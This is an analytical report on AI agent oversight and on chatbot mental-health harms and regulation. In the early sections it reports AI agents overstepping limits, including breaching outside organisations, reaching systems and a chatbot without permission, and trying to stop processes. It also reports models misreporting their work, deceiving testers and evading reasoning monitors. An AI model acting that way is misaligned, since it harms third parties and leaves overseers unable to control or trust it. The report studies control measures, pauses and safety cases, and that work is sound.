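| Act freely | A mistake changes nothing | Read file names and dates, find duplicates, draft a plan |
| Act and report | The company can undo the action cheaply | Move duplicates to an archive and list them in a daily report |
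| Ask first | Undoing the action is expensive or depends on outsiders | Empty the archive, pay for more storage, email a client about an old project |
| Never | The loss could be severe, and a quick approval is too weak a safeguard | Delete backups or files a court has ordered the company to keep, change its own permissions |

The archive is the main safeguard here because it replaces deletion, which would need approval, with a move that anyone can reverse. The company still has to decide how long to keep the archived files. Ninety days is long enough for someone to notice that a file they use every month is missing, but not one that the accountants open once a year.

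The agent could ask for approval once, with a summary and a separate list of the 30 files it was least sure about. It should not ask about 40,000 files individually, because people who approve a long series of harmless requests stop reading them.

The "never" level shouldn't depend on the agent following instructions, since OpenAI's internal model had clear instructions about where to post and didn't follow them. An agent without the password to the backups is much less likely to delete them than one that has the password but is told not to use it.

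Permissions for single actions also miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. An agent might move a salary spreadsheet into a project folder and later share the folder with a contractor. Each step could look fine to the person approving it. OpenAI found the same weakness in its own controls and added a monitor that reviews the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

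### How much freedom users give

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how often users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, switched to automatic approval. At the time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. New users switched to automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, according to the findings reproduced in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. People who had used Claude Code for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki.

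Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops and waits for the user. Someone who approves every step can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. As they gain experience, users seem to move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

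The median agent turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September and early January.

Anthropic concludes that users give its models less freedom than the models can handle. The data can't establish this, because an interruption may mean that the user caught a serious mistake or just changed their mind. The data also don't show how many mistakes users missed. Some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people who always wanted it and took a while to change the default. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may trust the agent more than other people would after the same amount of practice. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their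 code, so their habits are a poor guide to how much freedom people should give an agent that pays invoices.

In August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, users no longer approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had approved 97% of requests, and that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. Business customers who chose to adopt it also completed about 25% more code changes, though they may have been faster anyway.

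The 97% approval rate suggests that Claude Code was asking about too many safe, routine commands. It doesn't prove that users were careless, since most requests were probably for commands of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result of so many requests "approval fatigue". Dropping the requests for reversible actions should make people more attentive to the rest, which can make oversight of dangerous commands stricter. Dropping the requests for irreversible actions as well is harder to justify, especially on the basis of tests run by the company that sells the agent.

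### The incidents of 2026

In June an experimental OpenAI model gained access to Australia's Medicare portal. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes what the model reached as a health system database.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They compromised outside accounts and got into Hugging Face's systems, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

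On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that harmful code from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, looked for similar behaviour in 122 runs. According to a Constellation Research headline, Claude Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks in 19 instances. If each came from a different run, that is about 16% of runs. Safety testers often choose situations that encourage a model to misbehave, so this share is a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, it makes it harder to dismiss the companies' incidents as one-off accidents.

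By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This figure does not measure severity, so a failed login could count the same as a stolen database.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI had already suspended the long-running internal model that posted its results publicly. It turned the failures into new tests, added the session monitor, and replayed some of the earlier situations to check the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to stop every process it could on a frozen machine, but the command never ran. OpenAI then restored limited access, several weeks before it described the episode on 20 July.

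OpenAI presented the episode as evidence for releasing models gradually and watching them closely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, on the same day, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training because its agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Much of the work on Astra also waited for more secure computing environments, though OpenAI moved safety research into them first. The company wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

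The August post also says that if a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they don't, they are expected to pause the activity.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot that it had no permission to use. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), a monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours more. Staff were confused because an automatic stop they expected didn't happen. Roughly nine tenths of the exposure therefore came after detection, and a faster monitor would have made little difference. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which the company's *Safety* page describes as a new way to track and stop AI workloads.

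After the September incident, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models used tools. During the 11-day pause, teams of agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research systems and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed on 1 October. OpenAI now trains frontier models with web pages stored offline instead of live internet access.

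By the reasoning on option value, this pause was useful because OpenAI learned things it could act on. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company found no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed, which does not rule out routes that take more effort. Separately, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review. OpenAI says it has repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

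Anthropic paused less. On 31 August 2026, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January.

| Restriction | Began or announced | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running internal model | Before July | Limited internal access restored by July |
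| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI models meant for release | Announced 18 August | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | Announced 18 August | Restarted 28 August |
| Tool use by OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September | Training and internal use resumed 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Never released, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Announced 31 August | Paused for several weeks |
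| First stage of training for Anthropic's next model | Due in November | Postponed to January |

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant to take on harder tasks with less human help, but in tests it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users accurately what it had done. It also carried on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The model had become less "lazy", or less likely to give up on a task, but an agent that keeps trying to get past obstacles is also more likely to get past deliberate restrictions.

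The decision to pull GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from the September pause. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Astra was not one of the paused models and that OpenAI hoped to train its base model further. He also notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as normal business because the model would not have been good for users. That description is reasonable, since an agent that misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was unsafe but popular.

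Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after shelving its predecessor, GPT-6.1. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That is uncomfortably close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1's release. OpenAI may have good grounds for thinking the new fault is milder, but it had published no threshold for honest reporting that would let anyone else check.

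### A safety case before training

On 28 September, the day the news about GPT-6.1 broke, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case like those engineers write, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as arguments about whether to deploy a system. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it.

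A safety case for a training run might claim that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. The argument would have three parts: that the model can't reach the internet, supported by failed attempts to break out; that monitors notice such attempts, supported by tests with planted misbehaviour; and that staff can stop the run within minutes, supported by drills. The incident of 20 September would have refuted the third claim even though the monitor worked, and writing the claims down separately makes it easier to see which one failed.

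Under OpenAI's proposal, 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a "dissent report", to which the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the argument, every affected run must pause. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and the company publishes its findings after serious incidents.

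These are good rules, and the dissent report is probably the best of them because it makes finding fault somebody's job. But executives of the company that wants the model hold every veto. The proposal would not meet the engineering standard that Khlaaf and Myers West defend, under which someone other than the developer sets the acceptable level of risk.

There may also be too little evidence for the size of the runs. If testers make 3,000 attempts to break out and all of them fail, the formula for failure-free testing rules out only success rates above about 1 in 1,000. If the model attempts 2 million tasks in training and tries to break out in one of every hundred, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would still allow 20 escapes. The developer therefore has to rely on several independent safeguards, and some of these may weaken as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading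 monitors that read its reasoning in some tests, so a safety case that depends on such monitors would need new evidence for each model.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. By 18 November, the company described safety cases as one of the processes it had introduced.

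### Harm before release

The incidents of 2026 are a serious problem for staged rollout as developers usually practise it. OpenAI says the research models behind the Hugging Face attack were never meant for the public, and Anthropic's models reached three organisations during evaluations. No public release plan, however cautious, would have protected the victims, because the harm came before the first stage of release. The victims also weren't users of the models, so limiting the number of early users would not have helped them.

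A safety case required before training comes early enough to matter, but the September proposal covers only part of the period before release. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposal applies to reinforcement learning and not to internal or external deployment. The proposal would have covered the run of 20 September, but not the internal model that employees were already using when it posted its results publicly. Evaluations outside a training run, like Anthropic's, would need their own rule. OpenAI's later process fills some of the gap by requiring a safety review before employees get a model.

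OpenAI's argument for learning from limited use is still somewhat persuasive, because its tests had missed the internal model's behaviour and use by a small group of employees revealed it with little harm to anyone. But OpenAI had restricted access to the model more effectively than it had restricted what the model could reach. For a chatbot, limiting who can use it often has nearly the same effect as limiting its reach, because most of the harm falls on the person in the conversation. An agent connected to the internet can harm strangers during its first test, so its developer needs to restrict its reach before deciding how many people may use it.

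Such restrictions slow research and take up computing power, and a company that accepts them alone may fall behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own pause set it back competitively and wants common rules partly for that reason. The setback is real, but 11 days is short compared with the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected rivals to need to match Mythos. Keeping an unreleased model off the internet also mainly inconveniences the company training it, whereas delaying a chatbot may deprive users of something they would have valued.

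## Emotional reliance on chatbots: evidence of harm and benefit

A chatbot can harm the person using it over months of conversations that each look harmless and that often nobody else sees. This harm is harder to trace than a software agent's break-in to a server, which logs usually record.

*Emotional reliance* is depending on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it displaces other people or impairs daily life. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses a similar definition and gives the example of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

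Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening. If she is practising Spanish for a new job, that is only frequent use. If she has grown fond of the chatbot and would miss it, but still sees her friends every Saturday, she is attached to it. She relies on it once she stops seeing her friends because the chatbot is easier company.

Delusion is a separate problem from emotional reliance, though some people have both, and OpenAI tests its models for each separately. A chatbot that tells a man he is right to believe his neighbours can read his thoughts may do serious harm in one evening, even if he feels no attachment to it. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts of mental-health harm linked to chatbots, in which companionship was the most common reason for use, at 20%. Because people volunteered these accounts, they can't be used to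 estimate how often such harm occurs.

### Why this harm is hard to catch

Reviewers need a measure of emotional reliance before they can apply a threshold, and researchers have not agreed on one. Some use questionnaires about how much people need the chatbot, others ask how sad people feel when a conversation ends, and OpenAI looks for signs of reliance in conversations. The clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. The company has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, but these tests score the model's replies and not what happens to users, so a model could do well by suggesting every night that a user call a friend, even if that user still has no other company.

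A staged rollout would need unusually long stages. In the student trials covered by *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, participants used the chatbots for about 7 days to 16 weeks. Early groups would also need to be large. If 0.15% of users show signs of heavy reliance, as OpenAI estimates, a group of 1,000 would contain one or two such people on average and would have a 22% chance of containing none.

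Software could scan private conversations for signs of trouble without a stranger reading them. But some risks only become clear over time, and OpenAI calls recognising them a "difficult, long-term challenge" because the signs can be subtle and scattered across ordinary messages.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that Reddit posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after the release of GPT-4o and long before OpenAI publicly committed to addressing it. Forum posts can't show how many people are worse off, but OpenAI could have used them to decide what to measure.

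### Trials with general-purpose chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, they found that people who used either voice ended slightly less dependent on it than those who typed, by roughly 0.1 on a scale of 1 to 5. Those given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent, so the trial gives no clear support for keeping chatbots off personal subjects.

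The most quoted result is that heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose partner left in the second week might well have talked more and felt lonelier as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall.

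*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion analysis, covered more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users. It found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. Averages can therefore be misleading. If one person in 100 became two points more dependent and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 0.02 points, which a trial of this size would almost certainly miss.

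The largest trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a chatbot's warmth causes attachment. The researchers adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user, for example by claiming to have feelings. 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people talked to one version only once.

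Over the four weeks, people felt sadder at parting from the warmer versions than from the colder ones, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, but warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. People also found the warmer versions more engaging, though the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. A developer that trains a model on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm one later. OpenAI made a similar mistake with its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

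Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of developing dependency, meaning that they became sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. Some people who talked to the cold versions also showed this pattern. The warm versions added about one case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional subjects. A moderately warm model produced the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level of warmth.

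Four weeks is still a short period, and *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covered about a year. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again at the end of that time. People who kept up more intensive use had lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person accounted for most of the link. The link was weak, since a large difference in early use (one standard deviation) went with well-being only about 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use.

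Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use and time with other people in the same survey, so they cannot tell which changed first. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a user who felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". That user's isolation may well have come before the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues' study would also understate the harm if the people doing worst were among the 63% who did not answer the second survey.

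Some habitual use of companion chatbots may have little to do with companionship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. The paper also describes an audit that found five of six major companion apps used tactics such as guilt to keep users from leaving a conversation. Developers could remove those messages without taking comfort away from anyone.

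### Chatbots designed for treatment

Treatment chatbots have produced some better results, but under closer supervision. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) tested Therabot, developed by Dartmouth College researchers, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants* reports on an Israeli study that compared the chatbot Kai with group therapy. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* covers Wysa, which patients in London used while waiting for therapy. Yesil's *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (2026) describes a year-long American trial with new and expectant mothers from ethnic minorities.

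| Chatbot | People | Length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults | 4 weeks | Waiting list | Depression symptoms fell by 51% on average in users with depression |
| Kai | 995 students | 12 weeks, then 3 months' follow-up | Group therapy, waiting list | Anxiety about 2.2 points lower than in either group, on a 21-point scale |
| Wysa | 76 patients | 12 weeks | Waiting without the app | Almost identical change in depression |
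| Maternal health chatbot | 400 mothers | 12 months | Monthly children's books | No significant effect on anxiety or depression |

The 51% figure comes from Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) and compares users before and after treatment. People on waiting lists often improve too, so the chatbot's own contribution was probably smaller. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) note in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* that the trial of this chatbot, Therabot, excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, used a second model to detect crises, and had clinicians review every message the chatbot sent. The trial therefore supports a closely supervised service for selected patients, but it provides little evidence about general chatbots that people confide in without supervision.

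Kai's advantage is less impressive than it looks. Its users' anxiety score fell by only about one point, from 7.27 to 6.28, and the rest of the difference came from the other groups getting worse. Group therapy reduced anxiety no more than the waiting list did, so it was a weak comparison. Each group had about 20 students. The trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, and 35% of participants dropped out, according to Counsel & Heal's *Group Therapy Trial Shocker* (2026). *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports similar benefits in 977 students, but the two studies' designs are so similar that many of the students may have been counted in both.

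The only year-long trial in the table found no benefit. Mothers who used the chatbot more were more anxious, though their anxiety may have led them to use it more. The Wysa trial lost contact with 30 of its 76 patients, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

### Unsafe replies and OpenAI's counts

Moore and colleagues tested general models against standards drawn from ten clinical documents. The models' responses, including those from newer and larger models, expressed stigma towards people with mental illness and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking. The researchers conclude that such models should not replace therapists.

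Those experiments measured replies, not what happened to patients, and developers have since replaced the models. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations. If independent tests confirm this, it is a real improvement, but about half of the undesired replies would remain.

OpenAI also estimated how many people show signs of distress in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

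| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Headlines such as TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) are therefore roughly right about the scale. But the figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of these users would have been ill or suicidal without it, and some may have felt better after the conversation. The categories also overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice.

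False alarms make the estimates even less certain. Suppose that 0.05% of users are in trouble, and that OpenAI's software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.15% of all users, and more than two thirds of the flags would be mistakes. The software may also miss people who rely heavily on ChatGPT but never mention it. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) reports that a review of 119 papers identified 22 types of harm from such chatbots but found that the frequency of even well-known faults, such as flattery, remained unclear.

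### Deaths alleged in lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon discussing suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions. OpenAI denies causing his death. In its November 2025 answer, it said that Adam had broken its terms of use and had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. The company also says that the complaint quotes his conversations selectively. The logs are under seal, so outsiders cannot check either account, and no court appears to have decided the case by early December 2026.

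More lawsuits followed, including seven in California in November 2025 and three announced in October 2026 by Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation representing families. One of the latest concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his family's account that he had no history of mental illness and used ChatGPT only occasionally before he spent three months discussing philosophy with it. His parents allege that he asked it about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that OpenAI warned nobody. If that is accurate, the main failure was in the response to a crisis, and he may never have relied on the chatbot emotionally.

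Complete logs could show what a chatbot told someone who died, but not whether that person would otherwise have lived. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often such deaths happen, because it depends on publicity and on whether families find a lawyer. But even one well-documented case can reveal a fault worth repairing. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations, which distressed people are likely to have. OpenAI later reported over 95% reliability in a deliberately difficult test of long conversations, which still allows for failure in up to one in 20 conversations of that kind.

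### When withdrawal hurts

Withdrawing a chatbot can hurt the people who rely on it. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion app, abruptly removed erotic role-play, and some users described the change as losing a partner. The company restored it for existing users the next month. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises research in which Replika users reported intense feelings of loss after such sudden changes.

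OpenAI faced the same problem in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users who were attached to the older model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites a study of an online community of people with AI partners that also found grief over such changes.

Restoring GPT-4o relieved some users' distress but may have prolonged the reliance that caused it. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, clinicians found 42% fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, so the people most upset by GPT-4o's removal were asking for the model that handled their situation worse. Their grief shows that OpenAI could not simply return them to how they were before they used the model. It does not prove that the relationship was bad for them, since people also grieve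 for good relationships.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that most people would easily get over losing a chatbot they had known only briefly. When the trial ended, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot. Only 2% to 3.5% of them felt worse afterwards, except with the coldest version, where 15.8% did. But participants had talked to the chatbot for only five to ten minutes a day for a month, and they knew when the study would end. Someone who has confided in the same chatbot for two years may find losing it much harder.

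Suppose that 100,000 people rely heavily on a chatbot. Keeping it available seriously harms 500 of them a month, while removing it abruptly would seriously harm 2,000 at once. After four months, keeping it will have harmed as many people as removing it would have, and the harm will continue. If two months' notice and some support would cut the number harmed by removal to 500, a gradual withdrawal would harm about 1,500 people in total, including 1,000 during the notice period. These numbers are invented, and no published trial appears to compare abrupt with gradual withdrawal. But a developer should plan the withdrawal before launch, because every month on the market may add people whom withdrawal would hurt.

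### People with no other help

Moore and colleagues report that only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it. A chatbot that is worse than a therapist could still help someone on a nine-month waiting list. Moore and colleagues also cite a survey of more than a thousand Replika users, some of whom said the chatbot had helped them avoid acting on suicidal thoughts. Those reports are no easier to verify than the claims in the lawsuits, but a regulator who considers only the deaths will not account for any lives that chatbots save.

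Convenience affects whether people use mental health support. WashU's *Study finds digital therapy app improves student mental health* (2026) describes a trial with more than 6,200 students. Nearly 75% of those offered a therapy app used it at least once, while only 30% of those referred to campus services reported any treatment within six months. Using an app once is a much lower bar than receiving treatment, but the app group also had fewer symptoms two years later. The app did not use AI, and human coaches supported its users by text message. The trial shows that easy access to a tested treatment can help, but most people who confide in ChatGPT do not get such a treatment.

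Findings on loneliness are also mixed. *CoMPASS* cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did, and several that link companion chatbot use with greater loneliness. Both results could be true if chatbots comfort people in the short term but make it easier for some of them to stay at home in the long term, or if they help most people slightly and harm a few badly.

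To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to randomly assign people to have a chatbot or not, and follow them long enough to see who withdraws from friends and who gets better. They would also need far more participants to measure rare harms. Suppose that 0.5% of people without the chatbot have a serious crisis in a year, and that using it doubles the rate to 1%. A trial would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kirk and colleagues followed 3,534 people in total for a month.

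## Therapy and companion chatbots: trials, age limits and bans

Nobody has run a trial long and large enough to show how often chatbots seriously harm the people who confide in them, but governments and companies have set limits. Some limits require clinical proof before sale, and others depend on the user's age. Lawmakers have also imposed duties that companies must meet while people are using their chatbots, and several states have banned some or all AI therapy.

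| Limit | What it demands before use | Who gets no protection | Who may lose a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical proof | Evidence that the product is safe and works | Users of chatbots that claim to treat nothing | Patients waiting for approval |
| Age limit | A guess at the user's age, or proof of it | Adults, and minors who pass as adults | Minors, and adults who can't or won't prove their age |
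| Duties during use | A notice and a plan for crises, but no proof of benefit | People whose distress the software misses | Few people |
| Ban on AI therapy | A licensed professional responsible for the care | Users of general chatbots | People who can't get a therapist |

### When software becomes a medical device

Under US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. A wellness product only promotes a healthy lifestyle. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) explains that claims to promote relaxation or manage stress are wellness claims. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) policy covers only low-risk products.

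A company can probably sell a chatbot without FDA review if the chatbot leads people through breathing exercises, asks about their day and is advertised as a way to manage stress. If the company advertises the same chatbot as helping to treat an anxiety disorder, it no longer qualifies as a wellness product, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker by an app vendor. The company would then need evidence and the FDA's permission.

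Careful wording doesn't always exempt a product from FDA review. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* (2026) warns that what the software does can also bring it under review, for instance if it appears to make clinical decisions. The FDA could also argue that a chatbot that talks to suicidal people isn't low-risk, whatever its maker calls it. But the incentive is still odd, because a company that runs a good trial and wants to advertise the result has to go through review, while a competitor with a similar chatbot and no trial can sell it as stress relief.

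Motivista, a prescription app that the FDA cleared in July 2026, shows what clinical proof can look like. It treats symptoms of schizophrenia such as low motivation and does not use generative AI. Its maker, Click Therapeutics, reports in *FDA Clears Motivista (CT-155), the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Schizophrenia Symptoms* (2026) that symptoms improved by 6.8 points over 16 weeks in people who used the app and by 4.2 points in people who used a dummy app. The dummy app group therefore improved well over half as much as the treated group.

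### What the FDA's advisers wanted

At a meeting on generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025, the FDA asked an advisory committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers thought such a chatbot could give people earlier and broader access to therapy, especially in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to examine each patient before prescribing it and to agree a plan with the patient in case symptoms got worse. They also suggested a one-tap button for reaching emergency help.

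The advisers wanted trials to count harms and the warning signs that a chatbot missed. They doubted that a waiting list, which the Therabot trial used, was the right comparison. When the FDA asked about selling a chatbot without a prescription and letting it diagnose people by itself, they were more comfortable with this for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. They called for long trials by independent investigators and said such a chatbot might have to perform as well as one with human involvement. For children and adolescents, they wanted developers to design a separate version for each age group.

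Requiring a chatbot to be as reliable as a supervised one sets a high threshold, which makes sense if patients could otherwise use the supervised version. But the patient in the FDA's example had repeatedly refused therapy, so the realistic alternative may have been no therapy.

The committee's chair also said the meeting would not focus on "broadly available generative AI tools", according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). So the advice concerned products that hardly existed rather than the chatbots people were already using.

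### A pilot that skips prior approval

By November 2026, the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*. Through a pilot called TEMPO, however, it has let two companies offer AI mental health products without authorisation. Companies in the pilot can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale (Federal Register, 2025). The FDA limits TEMPO to devices without a potential for serious risk and plans to admit up to about ten companies in each of four areas of care.

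MedTech Dive reports that Limbic and SonderMind joined the FDA pilot in August 2026. Limbic's service, Unpacked, offers Medicare patients with depression or anxiety 20-minute telephone sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with an AI voice. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, clinicians review each patient's progress and the content of the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over. SonderMind's app supplements therapy or medication, and the company says people who are suicidal, manic or psychotic should not use it.

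The FDA acknowledges in its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the devices in the pilot work for the uses it covers. The pilot is therefore an early stage of a rollout, with clinicians as the main safeguard. How well they can protect patients depends on their workload. If a clinician supervised 200 patients who each had one 20-minute session a week, the AI would produce about 67 hours of conversation a week. The clinician would have to rely on summaries and alerts, which might miss the same signs the AI missed.

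The companies must report data from real use, which could reveal common harms. Without a comparison group, however, the data cannot show how many patients would have improved anyway.

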